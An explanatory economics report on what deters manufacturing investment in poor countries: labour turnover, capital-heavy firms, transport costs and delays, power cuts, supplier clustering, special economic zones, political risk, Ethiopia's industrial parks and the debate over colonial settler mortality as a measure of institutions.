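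Most of that loss comes in the first few months. Clark cites American data from the early 1920s in which mill workers with 10 to 20 years' experience earned only 39% more than those with one to two years. Japanese mills did well with girls who left when they married. Factories outside Africa also lose workers. Cheng and Park, in *Can Chinese Manufacturing Firms Cope with Rising Labor Costs?*, report annual turnover of 26% in 2015–16 in Guangdong, the centre of China's export industry. That rate implies a stay of about four years, which is long enough to recover the cost of training, while a stay of a few months may not be. Short stays may also explain why the Ethiopian factory offered so little training, although poor training could itself be one reason people left.

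### Factories with many machines and few jobs

In the African wage table, Ethiopian firms had almost six times as much capital per worker as Bangladeshi ones, and Kenyan firms had nine times as much. This looks odd because the standard growth model predicts that capital earns high returns where it is scarce and that firms in poor countries use many workers and few machines.

Diao, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, found the same pattern in Tanzania and Ethiopia. They used yearly data on manufacturers with ten or more employees, from 2008 to 2016 in Tanzania and from 1996 to 2017 in Ethiopia. The larger, most productive firms used about as much capital per worker as Czech firms, and sometimes more, although the Czech Republic is around 20 times richer. These firms raised their productivity but hired few extra people. Most new manufacturing jobs were in small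 and informal firms, where productivity grew little. In Taiwan and Vietnam, by contrast, firms with ten or more workers took a rising share of manufacturing jobs when growth accelerated.

In 16 African countries, economy-wide output per worker grew by about 2.6% a year from 2001 to 2018. Nearly three-quarters of that growth came from people moving into more productive sectors, mainly out of farming. Productivity growth within manufacturing, construction, trade, transport and business services contributed nothing on average. If a factory's output per worker stays flat, any wage increase raises its labour cost per unit of output by the same percentage.

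Diao and colleagues suggest that firms in countries with cheap labour have little choice but to buy labour-saving machines. Engineers design most machinery for rich countries, where wages are high, and a firm selling to foreign buyers has to match the quality of competitors who use that machinery. Even clothing, typically a poor country's first industry, now needs more capital. Foreign garment firms that entered Vietnam after 2014 have four to five times as much capital per worker as those that came earlier.

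In VoxEU's *Africa's manufacturing puzzle*, the same economists doubt that wages are the main obstacle, since payroll is only 11–12% of value added in Tanzanian and Ethiopian manufacturing, and 20–24% in garments and textiles. At 12%, halving every wage would save a firm 6% of its value added, which is unlikely to change many decisions about where to build.

This is a fair point about existing firms, but they may be the ones for which wages matter least. A clothing company that chose Bangladesh over Tanzania because of wages does not appear in Tanzanian data. High labour costs could therefore have kept out the kind of firm that hires thousands of people, leaving the refineries, cement works and food processors for which those costs matter little. Both explanations can be true, but they have different consequences. If wages are the obstacle, better management and lower turnover could bring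 in labour-intensive factories, whereas if technology is the obstacle, new factories will create few jobs however cheap the workers are.

### How Chinese manufacturers responded to rising wages

Chinese wages rose fast enough in the 2000s and 2010s to test whether factories would leave for cheaper countries. Xu, Gelb and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting to Rising Costs in Chinese Light Manufacturing*, interviewed 640 exporters of home appliances, clothing, shoes and toys in four cities. Real wages at these firms grew by 10.8% a year between 2014 and 2016, and more firms named wages as their main problem than anything else.

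| Main response to rising costs and other pressures, 2014–16 | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Upgrade technology | 31% |
| Control costs more tightly | 27% |
| Change products or expand markets | 24% |
| Close operations | 8% |
| Relocate, within China or abroad | 6% |

Unit labour cost helps explain why upgrading is popular. If better machines raise output per worker by 10.8% a year, wages can grow at that rate without raising the labour cost of each pair of shoes. A firm that upgrades also keeps its suppliers and trained staff.

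Only 36 firms named relocation as their main response, and half of those preferred to move within China. Sixty-two firms had invested abroad or planned to within three years, and most of them favoured South-East Asia. Three had invested in Africa, all of them shoe manufacturers in Ethiopia, and two others named Africa as a preferred destination.

The survey understates how much production left China, because it could not include firms that had already moved away entirely, and parent companies may have built plants abroad that their Chinese subsidiaries did not report. Of the 62 firms that had invested abroad, nearly three-quarters first did so after 2010, so the pace was picking up. Shoe manufacturers were much more willing to move than other firms, and 14% chose to relocate abroad.

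More than half of the firms that planned to invest abroad said low-cost labour was their main consideration, but nearly half said their major customers had the most influence on where they went. Just over half of the 640 firms had fewer than 300 employees, 91% had a single plant, and two-thirds made goods to other companies' designs. Xu and colleagues describe the move as a collective action problem, because a small firm can hardly set up in a new country unless its big customers and the neighbouring firms it depends on go too.

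## What do power, transport and suppliers add to costs?

A factory that sews shirts or assembles phones in a poor country usually imports most of its materials and exports what it makes, so it pays for transport twice. Both costs come out of the small part of the price left for wages and profit. Suppose a product sells abroad for $100 and contains $60 of imported inputs, which leaves $40. If transport adds 10% to the cost of the inputs and takes 10% off the sale price, the factory pays $66, receives $90 and has $24 left. At 20%, it pays $72, receives $80 and has $8 left. At 25%, it has nothing left for wages or profit.

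Radelet and Sachs (1998), in *Shipping Costs, Manufactured Exports, and Economic Growth*, made this argument with data from export processing zones, where governments let factories import materials duty-free if they export the product. Their typical coastal exporter, with shipping costs of 12%, spends 60% of the value of its output on imports and 10% on local inputs, leaving 30% for wages and profit. If the same factory moved to a landlocked country, where shipping costs 18%, the share left for wages and profit would shrink to 21%. Wages in Philippine zones came to about 14% of output, so if the owners kept their profit, pay would have to fall by nearly two-thirds. An electronics factory, which imports more of its product's value, would lose about half of its combined wages and profit.

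Shipping costs vary between countries by much more than six percentage points. From 1965 to 1990, freight and insurance added about 11% to the value of imports in Thailand and 12% in Bangladesh, but 27% in Burkina Faso, 34% in Chad and 42% in Mali. These IMF figures are crude because the fund's staff estimated many of them and seldom updated them. Landlocked Uganda's figure, for instance, is slightly below Bangladesh's, which is hard to believe.

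In 1995, sending a container to northern Europe cost $1,380 from Tanzania, but $3,880 from landlocked Rwanda and $4,530 from landlocked Burundi, both by road through Tanzania. Distance was only part of the reason, since sending a container from Malawi through Tanzania cost $1,730 by rail but $3,090 by road. None of the 15 developing countries whose manufactured exports grew fastest relative to GDP between 1965 and 1990 was landlocked.

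Ocean shipping has become cheaper since then, partly because of containers, but this does little for a factory whose main expense is transport to the port.

### Moving goods inland

The cost of that journey is hard to measure because higher prices inland may reflect better goods or higher traders' margins as well as higher transport costs. In *Who's Getting Globalized?*, Atkin and Donaldson (2015) tracked the prices of identical branded products in surveys from Ethiopia and Nigeria between 2001 and 2010. They telephoned manufacturers and distributors to find out where each product was made or entered the country, then compared its price there with its price elsewhere. They also estimated how much traders changed their prices when the price at the source changed, which let them separate transport costs from traders' margins. Without these corrections, they would have underestimated the cost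 of distance by a factor of about four.

Distance raised costs four to five times as much in Ethiopia and Nigeria as in the United States. Moving a product 500 miles from its source instead of 50 added 20% to the average product's price in Ethiopia, 12% in Nigeria and 4% in the United States. The added cost in cents was higher in Nigeria than in Ethiopia, but it was a larger percentage of the price in Ethiopia because products there were cheaper.

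A shortage of roads explains little of the African disadvantage, which barely changed when Atkin and Donaldson measured distance along actual roads. When they used driving time, which partly reflects road quality, an hour's travel still cost about 2.5 times as much in Ethiopia as in the United States and 4 times as much in Nigeria. They suggest that old trucks, expensive fuel, long waits to load, half-empty vehicles and checkpoints where officials demand bribes account for some of the rest. A government that builds a good road could therefore find that freight charges fall much less than it had hoped.

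The products in the study were small consumer goods on their way to shops, and a full truckload of cloth probably costs less to move. Atkin and Donaldson checked their results against a survey of trucking firms, which also found higher costs in Africa, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Exporters can avoid most of the problem by building near a port, as they do in most countries, but those in landlocked countries such as Mali, Chad and Burundi cannot.

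### Delays

Slow delivery adds to costs even when freight is cheap. *Time as a Trade Barrier* (Hummels and Schaur, 2013) estimated the cost of delay from US imports, which can arrive quickly by air or slowly by sea. It inferred the value of a day from how much more buyers would pay for the air-freighted version of a product when the sea voyage was longer. Each day in transit was equivalent to a tariff of between 0.6% and 2.1% of the product's value. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2018) instead compared trade flows with the time that border procedures take, and found that an extra day was equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points.

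A day's delay matters 60% more for parts and components than for other goods, according to *Time as a Trade Barrier*, Brunel's summary of research by Hummels and Schaur. A factory may have to stop when one component is late, unless it holds large stocks of everything. Clothing retailers also need fast delivery, because they don't know which styles will sell and want to reorder the successful ones within the season.

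In *Calculating Tariff Equivalents for Time in Trade*, Hummels, Minor and colleagues (2007) compared how long goods spent in customs, in ports and on inland roads. Documents took extra time.

| | Days to import | Days to export |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| South Asia | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 28.5 | 18.9 |

An African factory therefore waited about 20 days longer for its materials than an East Asian one, and its products took about 14 days longer to leave. In the $100 example, at 0.6% a day, those delays would cost about $15 of the $40 available for wages and profit. At 2.1% a day, they would cost more than the whole $40. The calculation is rough, because it applies the value American buyers place on faster delivery to delays in African ports, and factories can plan around delays they expect. The figures for waiting times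 are also almost 20 years old. South Asia also had long waits, but Bangladesh still became a large clothing exporter, so delays this long do not rule out an export industry.

Hummels and colleagues found that delay added no cost for crude oil, coal or fertiliser, but about 2% a day for road vehicles. A slow port can ruin a factory that makes car parts but does little harm to an oil company, which helps explain why foreign investment in the poorest countries goes so heavily into oil and mining.

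### Power cuts

Managers mention electricity more than any other infrastructure problem, and a firm can deal with it on its own more easily than with a slow port. Solis, in *Defying Outages*, used the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys of firms in 159 economies. In sub-Saharan Africa, 72% of firms had suffered an outage in the previous year. Firms with outages had 7.6 in a typical month, each lasting 1.9 hours, for a total of about 14 hours, or 2% of the month. South Asian firms had more outages, but these were much shorter and totalled about five hours a month.

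Half of African firms own or share a generator. A small diesel generator costs about $10,000 and a 250-kilowatt one can cost $200,000, not including fuel. Small firms often can't borrow that much. Lashitew (2026), in *When the Lights Go Out*, studied 63,200 manufacturing plants in 121 developing countries and found that when outages got worse, even firms with generators lost revenue, and they spent more on fuel.

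Estimates of the sales that firms lose to power outages vary widely. The African Development Bank puts the loss at 3% of annual sales in Nigeria and as much as 10% in Mali and Chad, according to Nairametrics' *Power outages cost Nigerian firms 3% of annual sales* (2026). Solis cites research on 14 African countries that found firms' sales would rise by 85% if outages fell to South African levels. The 85% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Countries with frequent outages tend to have other problems that hold sales down, and statistical methods may not fully separate the effects of those problems from the effect of outages.

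The best evidence on existing factories comes from India. In *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?*, Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell (2014) used changes in hydroelectric power to measure the effect of shortages, because a year with little water flowing into the reservoirs leaves a state short of electricity however well its factories are doing. They also allowed for the direct effects of rainfall. In their simulation, the shortages of 2005 cut the average plant's revenue by 5.6% and its profit before fixed costs by 9.5%, but its productivity by only 1.5%.

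Power shortages reduced productivity less than revenue because a textile mill without power leaves the thread on its looms and uses it later. It wastes some of its workers' and machines' time, but not its materials, which make up about 70% of revenue in Indian manufacturing. Allcott and colleagues concluded that these effects explain little of the productivity gap between India and rich countries. Small plants lost two to three times as much of their profit as large ones because larger generators cost less per unit of power.

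These are short-run effects on existing factories. Allcott and colleagues also found some signs that plants in industries that use a lot of electricity were less likely to open in places with bad shortages. The surveys don't measure the output lost when a foreign company decides not to build an aluminium smelter or a spinning mill because of the power supply. For sewing clothes, which takes little electricity, outages probably cost a few percent of sales, less than the cost of being far from a port.

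Only 45% of people in low-income countries have electricity. Extending the grid doesn't guarantee a reliable supply, because only 40% of power utilities in low- and middle-income countries cover the cost of the power they supply. In India, state-owned distributors sold power to farmers far below cost, lost money and then skimped on maintenance. Allcott and colleagues propose offering factories cheaper power if they accept more power cuts. Factories with generators would take the offer, and in the researchers' simulations the losses from shortages fell by more than 90%.

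### Why factories and suppliers wait for each other

Agglomeration is the cost advantage firms gain from being near suppliers, customers and skilled workers. In the transport example, if the factory can buy its $60 of inputs from a neighbour at the world price, it pays for transport only on the finished product.

| Transport cost | Left for wages and profit if inputs come from abroad | Left if inputs come from next door |
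|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $40 |
| 10% | $24 | $30 |
| 20% | $8 | $20 |
| 25% | $0 | $15 |

A new industry rarely has such neighbours, because a fabric mill needs many customers to pay for its machines. Suppose transport costs 10% in Belmar, a clothing factory needs $27 per $100 of sales to cover wages and a normal profit, and a mill needs five clothing factories to break even. A single factory would have to import its fabric and would have only $24 left, so no one would build it, and without factories no mill would open. If five factories opened together, the mill would open too and each factory would have $30. Belmar could therefore end up with or without a clothing industry at the same wages and with the same ports.

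The same is true of other services. Shipping lines call less often at ports with little cargo, which lengthens delays there and discourages exporters. Experienced machinists and repair shops gather where there are already factories to employ them. Xu and colleagues noticed this problem among small Chinese exporters, who could hardly leave without their customers and suppliers.

Belmar can escape if something keeps the first few factories going while they still import their fabric. A subsidy of $3 per $100 of sales would be enough, and the government could end it when the mill opened. Cutting the transport cost to 8% would also work, because a lone factory would then have just over $27. But if transport cost 20%, a factory would have only $20 even with a mill next door, so it would leave as soon as the subsidy ended.

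Bangladesh is a real example of an escape. In 1979 a new Bangladeshi company, Desh Garments, sent 130 employees to South Korea to train with the conglomerate Daewoo. Rich countries had set quotas on Korean clothing, so Daewoo wanted to produce in a country that could still export more. The economist Yung Whee Rhee reported in *The Catalyst Model of Development* (1990) that 115 of the 130 left Desh within several years, and many of them set up or managed competing clothing firms.

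The quotas gave Bangladesh's first exporters a temporary advantage, much like Belmar's subsidy. The people who left Desh spread skills that a lone factory would have had to teach from scratch. The government also let exporters import fabric duty-free into supervised warehouses. Banks lent them the money for the fabric, with the foreign customer's order as security, so an owner did not need to have the $60 before earning the $100. Local mills opened later and now supply much of the fabric for knitted clothes such as T-shirts.

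### Special economic zones

Many governments have tried to produce the same result deliberately by creating special economic zones, where firms get some combination of duty-free imports, tax breaks, faster customs and more reliable power. For an assembly factory, the duty exemption alone can be decisive. A 20% tariff on $60 of inputs costs the factory $12, almost a third of the $40 it has for wages and profit. Zones also put factories close together, which gives suppliers a reason to locate nearby.

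Export processing zones have had very different results. Radelet and Sachs report that in 1986 the zones employed 12% of working-age people in Singapore and 9.5% in Mauritius, but only 0.5% to 1% in Malaysia, Taiwan and South Korea, and 0.2% or less in Ghana and Senegal. The share was also tiny in Bangladesh, even though its clothing industry was growing quickly, because most clothing factories operated outside the zones and got duty-free fabric anyway.

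Location seems to account for much of the difference. Nearly all the large zones were in coastal economies with good ports, and the main exception, Mexico, borders the United States. China's most famous zone, Shenzhen, borders Hong Kong, where manufacturers already had suppliers, customers and a major port. A zone can remove a tariff or a customs queue, but goods from Rwanda still have to travel a long way overland to the sea. Even a well-run zone may fail if investors fear war or broken contracts.

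Not all zones build up local suppliers. Factories in East Asian zones imported inputs worth about 60% of the value of their output in the 1970s and early 1980s, and for Malaysian electronics factories the share was 78%. Radelet and Sachs note that the imported share usually falls over time as local firms learn to make the inputs. If it doesn't, factories have little reason to stay when wages rise or tax breaks expire.

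Low wages are a weak attraction for this kind of production. The Center for Global Development's *Automation and AI* (2019) describes research by the economist Dani Rodrik and colleagues on global value chains, in which firms split the making of a product among several countries. Skills, equipment, logistics, institutions and nearness to large markets significantly affected which countries took part, but wage competitiveness did not. For products made outside such chains, wages were the only one of these factors that mattered. The $100 example suggests why. The more a factory imports, the smaller the share of its costs that cheap labour can reduce, and the more each extra day or mile adds to those costs.

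### Does better infrastructure bring growth, or follow it?

Countries with good roads and power are richer, but that doesn't show how much infrastructure raises income, because richer countries can also afford to build more of it. A government may build a motorway because factories are already filling the old road with trucks. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that new roads and generating capacity accounted for half of productivity growth in Indian manufacturing between 1972 and 1992. If growth itself led governments to build, that figure is too high. The bias can also run the other way, since a state's rapid growth may cause power shortages, which makes the shortages look less harmful than they are.

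Economic growth can draw people to the coast, but it doesn't change how much of a country's land is near the sea. Radelet and Sachs therefore checked their result using the share of land near the sea instead of the share of population. Countries with a larger share of coastal land still had faster growth in manufactured exports. This is good evidence that access to the sea matters, but weaker evidence about what a government could gain by building a railway to the coast.

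*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) comes closer to testing a particular investment. Undersea cables brought much faster internet to African coasts at different dates, but only towns already served by land cables got the higher speeds. The paper separates the effect of the internet from national growth by comparing people in these towns with people in unconnected places nearby, before and after each cable arrived. Employment rose in the connected places, including among less-educated workers, and the new jobs did not seem to come at the expense of neighbouring areas. In the countries with data on firms, more new firms opened and exports increased.

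Growth in the towns is unlikely to have attracted the cables, which ran to the coast for reasons that had little to do with any one inland town. But the towns already had land cables and usually electricity, so the same investment might achieve less in places with neither, where much of the population of the poorest countries lives. According to the International Telecommunication Union, only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that even mobile phone ownership remains limited in low-income countries.

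## How much do security and institutions matter to investors?

A factory takes years to repay its cost. In that time, an army may occupy it, a government may seize it, or a foreign tariff may wipe out its profit, even if the port and power supply are good. Economists call these dangers political risk. They use "institutions" to mean the laws, courts and official practices that limit these risks, and some think weak institutions are the main reason investors avoid poor countries.

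### What can go wrong

| Risk | What the investor can lose | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| War and crime | The plant, or months of output while roads are closed | Firms that need deliveries every day |
| Seizure of assets | The whole investment | Mines, oilfields and power stations, which cannot move |
| Contracts that courts do not enforce | Payments, deposits, rights to land | Firms with many local customers and suppliers |
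| Corruption | Money and time, in amounts the firm cannot predict | Firms that need many permits or customs clearances |
| Sudden changes in tax, currency or trade rules | Part of each year's profit, or a whole market | Exporters with thin margins |

Seizure is the simplest of these to price. Suppose a plant costs $10 million and could run for ever, and its owner could earn 8% a year somewhere safe. Without risk, the plant has to earn $800,000 a year, because $800,000 ÷ 0.08 = $10 million. Now suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the owner loses the plant, along with that year's profit, and gets no compensation. The chance that she still has it after t years is 0.95^t, so a yearly profit of C has a present value of

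C × [0.95/1.08 + (0.95/1.08)² + …] = C × 0.95/0.13 ≈ 7.3 × C

C has to be about $1.37 million for this to equal $10 million. The 5% risk raises the required return from 8% to 13.7%. A plant that earned 8% would be worth 58% of what it cost to build.

The return an investor requires also depends on how much of the plant's value she could recover. If she could always sell or ship out half of it, the required return would be 11.1%. A clothing firm has less to fear from seizure than an oil company because sewing machines are easier to ship out than a refinery. Investors can also buy insurance. MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurance agency, covers war, seizure and blocked currency transfers, and could in principle cover a data centre in a fragile state on the same terms. But if the true risk is 5% a year, an insurer that charges much less than 5% of the insured value is subsidising the investor.

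Changeable rules do a different kind of harm, because they give investors a reason to wait. Suppose the same $10 million plant will earn $1.6 million a year if a trade preference survives next year's vote and $400,000 if it does not, with even odds. On average it earns 10%, which is more than the safe 8%, and building now is worth $2.5 million more than it costs. But waiting a year and building only if the preference survives is worth about $4.6 million today, so the investor does better to wait.

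### What executives say

In 2017 the World Bank commissioned telephone interviews with 754 executives whose companies already had businesses in developing countries. The executives considered political stability and security, and a business-friendly legal and regulatory environment, more important than infrastructure, skills, and low labour and input costs (Kusek and Silva 2018, *What Investors Want*). The legal environment was important or critically important to 86% of them, and "critically important" meant that it could settle the decision by itself.

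Investors cared most about protecting money they had already spent. For 45%, a lack of legal guarantees for investments could be a deal-breaker, compared with one in five for a lack of tax breaks and other incentives. More than 90% valued the right to move currency in and out of the country, and legal protection against seizure, broken contracts and arbitrary official conduct. About three-quarters had encountered political risk on their own projects.

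A second survey in 2019 reached more than 2,400 executives in ten large middle-income countries, including China, Vietnam and Nigeria. The top three factors in their investment decisions were a supportive political environment, a stable economy and good regulation, which again ranked above low labour costs. According to the World Bank's *Global Investment Competitiveness Report 2019/2020* (2021), about two-thirds said that uncertainty over trade and investment policy had been important to their decisions in the past year. Half of the 29% who called it critically important had seen jobs, productivity or investment fall as a result.

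The World Bank's *Global Investment Competitiveness Report* concluded from the 2017 survey that stability and law "far outweigh" low taxes and labour costs. The answers don't fully support that conclusion for export factories. 71% of executives chose access to customers as their main motive. A brewer who wants to sell beer to Nigerians has to brew it in or near Nigeria, so he has little reason to compare Nigerian wages with Vietnamese ones. Executives who wanted to cut costs or build an export base cared more about wages, although they too put stability and law first. Only 8% of the companies had a business in any low-income country, so the survey left out nearly everyone who had looked at one and stayed away.

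Ranking factors by importance also doesn't show how people choose. Air passengers would probably rank safety above price and then book the cheapest ticket, because every airline they consider is safe enough. Investors may similarly rule out countries that seem dangerous and then compare costs among the rest. That would explain why, in Xu and colleagues' interviews, more than half of the Chinese exporters who planned to invest abroad gave low-cost labour as their main consideration, and why most of them favoured South-East Asia.

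### Institutions and foreign capital

Investors' actions are better evidence than their statements. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych (2008), in *Why doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?*, compared explanations for Lucas's puzzle using capital flows between 1970 and 2000 and found that low institutional quality was the leading one. They estimate that foreign investment in Peru would have been four times as large if its institutions had been as good as Australia's. This need not conflict with the low returns Caselli and Feyrer measured, since bad institutions also make plants less productive.

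The estimate has two weaknesses. First, it uses investment per person, which is bound to be larger in rich countries, and rich countries also have better institutions. Relative to the size of their economies, the least developed countries already receive more than their share of FDI. Second, the results vary with the method. Akhtar (2015), in *Essay on Determinants of Capital Inflows*, notes that studies of the puzzle reach dramatically different conclusions, attributes this partly to badly specified models, and disputes the claim that institutions fully explain the puzzle.

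More recent IMF work finds that, in its low-income group, countries that manage public money well and collect taxes competently attract more FDI, and that this matters more than the general quality of their institutions. A government that runs out of money is most likely to invent a new tax or stop firms from taking dollars out of the country, so good budgeting may be the best sign an investor has that the rules will last. Tax breaks and special economic zones went with higher FDI only where budgeting was already sound. These findings are correlations, and investors may also be responding to whatever made the budgeting good.

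### Ethiopia's industrial parks

Ethiopia tried to offer investors good conditions within industrial parks. In July 2015 it began building the $250 million Hawassa Industrial Park, south of Addis Ababa. The country now has 22 parks, modelled on China's special economic zones (Clynch, 2026, *Ethiopia follows China's lead with textile-focused industrial parks*). Chinese firms finance and operate most of the textile parks (Diarra, 2026, *Ethiopia Copies China's Textile Park Model to Chase Export Jobs*).

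The parks attracted more than 300 investors, according to Tsegaye Abebe, who runs the Ethiopian Cotton Association. Hawassa employed over 35,000 people at its peak, and 86% of its workers in 2019 were women. Economists at Peking University found that when a park opened, many more women in the area worked outside farming, while men's employment hardly changed. The applicants in Blattman and Dercon's study had gained little from factory jobs, but the parks clearly created such jobs.

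Part of Ethiopia's attraction was the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), an American law that lets eligible African countries sell to the United States without paying tariffs. The ordinary American tariff on a cotton T-shirt is 16.5%. In the $100 example, a factory with 10% transport costs has $24 left for wages and profit, but only about $11 if it has to absorb that tariff. Bangladesh's exporters pay the tariff, so the exemption could make up for Ethiopia's slow transport and inexperienced workers.

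Ethiopia then suffered three shocks close together. In the pandemic, buyers cut their orders by an average of 20%. In November 2020, a two-year war began between the federal government and the leaders of the northern region of Tigray. The fighting stopped work at the industrial park in Mekelle, Tigray's capital, and the park is still shut. President Joe Biden suspended Ethiopia from AGOA over human rights abuses in the war, effective January 2022.

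Hawassa is about 700 kilometres from Mekelle, and the war hurt it mainly through the suspension of Ethiopia's benefits under the trade law. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, had helped bring suppliers to Hawassa and ran its own factory there. It closed that factory in November 2021, the month Biden announced the suspension. The United Nations Development Programme concluded that the suspension had held back production and exports at foreign firms in the parks.

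No one can separate the effects of the pandemic, the war and the lost trade preference exactly. But the pandemic hit every clothing exporter, and Bangladesh's clothing exports still grew by more than a third in the year to June 2022, so the war and the lost preference probably contributed more to Ethiopia's later troubles. The high worker turnover that Blattman and Meyer recorded before 2020 would have been a problem even without these shocks.

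The case also shows that investors cannot always treat risks as separate. A factory owner in Hawassa could have correctly judged that the chance of fighting there was tiny and still lost her American customers because of fighting somewhere else. An industrial park can protect firms from power cuts and slow customs officers, but not from a decision made in Washington.

By 2026, more than three years after the Tigray war ended, Ethiopia had still not regained its duty-free access to the US market under AGOA. The programme itself lapsed in September 2025, and the renewal that Congress passed early in 2026 ran only to the end of that year. A factory that needs several years to repay its cost can hardly count on a preference that lasts for months, even in a country that qualifies. Ethiopian wages did become cheaper in dollars after the government floated the birr in July 2024, because the currency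 lost about half its value against the dollar within months.

The government is still looking for investors in textiles, clothing and leather, according to 2merkato's *Ethiopia Pushes to Attract Investors into Textile, Garment and Leather Manufacturing*. *Ethiopia Copies China's Playbook With Textile Parks* (2026) reports that people in the industry want the government to develop local cotton, improve transport and train workers. Ethiopia has more than three million hectares suitable for cotton but uses less than 3% of them. Local fabric would save the factories import costs, but it would not protect them from another war.

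### Oil and gas in war zones

Security matters more to some investors than to others. Angola was in a civil war from 1975 to 2002, yet its oil output rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2002, mostly with foreign companies' money. In the 1980s, Cuban soldiers sent to support Angola's communist government guarded an American company's oil installations while the United States armed the rebels.

High profits explain part of this. By the same present-value formula, an oilfield that earns 30% a year is worth developing even if the owner has a 15% chance of losing it each year, since the required return is then 27%. No shirt factory earns 30% a year for long, because competitors would copy it. Angola's oil was also mostly offshore. Companies could fly in staff, load tankers at sea and pay for guards, so they needed very little from the roads, courts and towns on land. Both sides in a war also usually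 want the oil to keep flowing, since each hopes to own it.

In Mozambique, an insurgency halted a gas project on land while one offshore went ahead. In March 2021 insurgents linked to Islamic State attacked the town of Palma, beside the site where the French company TotalEnergies was building a $20 billion plant to liquefy gas for export. The company evacuated its staff and suspended the project. Rwandan troops arrived that summer and helped retake the area, but construction did not fully restart until January 2026. At a 10% discount rate, revenue that arrives almost five years late loses about 36% of its value. Meanwhile, the Italian company Eni's floating gas plant off the same coast shipped its first cargo in November 2022.

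TotalEnergies came back for gas it could not get anywhere else, while PVH could get the same shirts from a dozen countries. A clothing factory also needs thousands of workers to get to it safely every day and trucks to reach the port on time. Besides reducing foreign investment, conflict therefore shifts what remains towards projects that employ few local people, which is the pattern in UNCTAD's figures for the least developed countries.

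### Why factories went to China and Bangladesh

China and Bangladesh are harder for the theory to explain, because investors did build factories there. China's constitution did not declare citizens' lawful private property inviolable until 2004, about 25 years after foreign firms began to arrive. Transparency International, which ranks countries by how corrupt experts and businesspeople think they are, put Bangladesh last every year from 2001 to 2005, yet the country's clothing exports grew by about a third over those years.

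China made promises to foreign investors that it did not make to local people. A 1979 law gave foreign joint ventures legal protection, and special economic zones offered them tax breaks, cheaper land and lighter regulation. The central government also gave power to local governments, as Clynch describes, so officials in Shenzhen could approve a project or build a road without waiting for Beijing. Those officials wanted growth, and investors they treated badly could move to another city.

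Many early investors also kept their exposure small. Hong Kong manufacturers often sent materials, and sometimes machines, to workshops across the border in mainland China and paid them a fee for the work. If a workshop cheated, the manufacturer stopped sending orders. Manufacturers didn't need courts to enforce these agreements, because a workshop would lose more if the orders stopped than if it kept its word.

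Bangladesh's foreign customers risked even less, since they seldom owned the factories. They paid by letter of credit, in which the customer's bank promises to pay once the exporter presents documents showing that the goods have shipped. Neither side had to rely on courts in the other's country. The duty-free warehouses that helped the industry start also limited how often exporters had to argue with customs officers over tariffs.

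In both countries, exporters found substitutes for a few institutions while the rest stayed weak, but these substitutes had limits. A customer can check a shirt when it arrives, but a firm that designs a new engine part with a supplier has to share its drawings and may have to pay for special tools, so it depends much more on enforceable contracts. Weak courts probably did more to keep Bangladesh from moving beyond clothing than to keep factories out.

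Weak institutions also harmed people other than investors. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several clothing factories and had floors added without permission, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The industry kept growing, although foreign brands and trade unions set up their own safety inspections because they did not trust the official ones.

Neither country had a war on its own territory while its export industry was taking off, although Bangladesh had coups and frequent strikes. Judging from these cases, physical security and an open route to the port seem close to essential for a factory, while independent courts and clean government are useful but not always necessary.

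### Do good institutions cause growth, or follow it?

Rich countries can afford better judges, and voters with property to lose demand them, so a correlation between institutions and income does not show which caused the other. Economists therefore look for something that changed institutions long ago and affects income now only through them. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, proposed using the death rates of Europeans in the colonies.

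In "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that where Europeans could survive, as in New Zealand, they settled in large numbers and demanded property rights and limits on government. Where most of them would have died, as in the Belgian Congo, colonial powers set up states to extract wealth. These institutions lasted after independence. If that is right, settlers' death rates before 1900 can predict how safe property is in former colonies today, and modern income cannot have caused the differences in safety that they predict.

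Acemoglu and colleagues collected death rates for 64 former colonies, mostly from records of soldiers. These rates explained about a quarter of the variation in a modern index of the risk that a government will seize investments. Countries where death rates predicted safer property were much richer. They estimated that with institutions as good as Chile's, Nigeria's income would in the long run be up to seven times as high. The actual gap was about elevenfold. African countries were no poorer than others with similar institutions.

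The method fails if the diseases themselves still keep countries poor. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers but did much less harm to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers in the British army died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers there.

The death rates were the weak point. In a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) found that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned another country's rate. Rates from French campaigns in western Mali were used for Niger, Cameroon, Angola and Uganda, among others. Mali's rate came from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of one force in two months. Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied this by six to get a yearly figure of 2,940 deaths per 1,000 men. The figures for 16 Latin American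 countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops, scaled up by a factor of 4.25.

Albouy also objected that some death rates came from soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who had worse food and water and died more often. Campaign rates were used more often for countries that are now poor, which biased the results in favour of the theory. When he dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for whether soldiers were on campaign, the link between death rates and institutions almost vanished. Without that link, the method cannot measure the effect of institutions on income.

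In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) agreed that some of the highest mortality rates were too high. When they capped all rates at 250 per 1,000, the figure a leading Victorian authority had given for the deadliest places, their results became stronger, and the link held even among the 28 countries that had their own rates. They said Albouy had discarded almost 60% of the sample despite good evidence about it and had classified campaigns inconsistently.

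The cap is a reasonable answer to the extreme figures, and it makes it unlikely that bad data explain the whole link. But 28 countries is still a small sample, and the sevenfold figure for Nigeria deserves little weight. Doubts about the data persist. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a blog post written after the three economists won the Nobel prize, reports a colleague's view that many economists distrust the paper, while noting that its theory could still be right.

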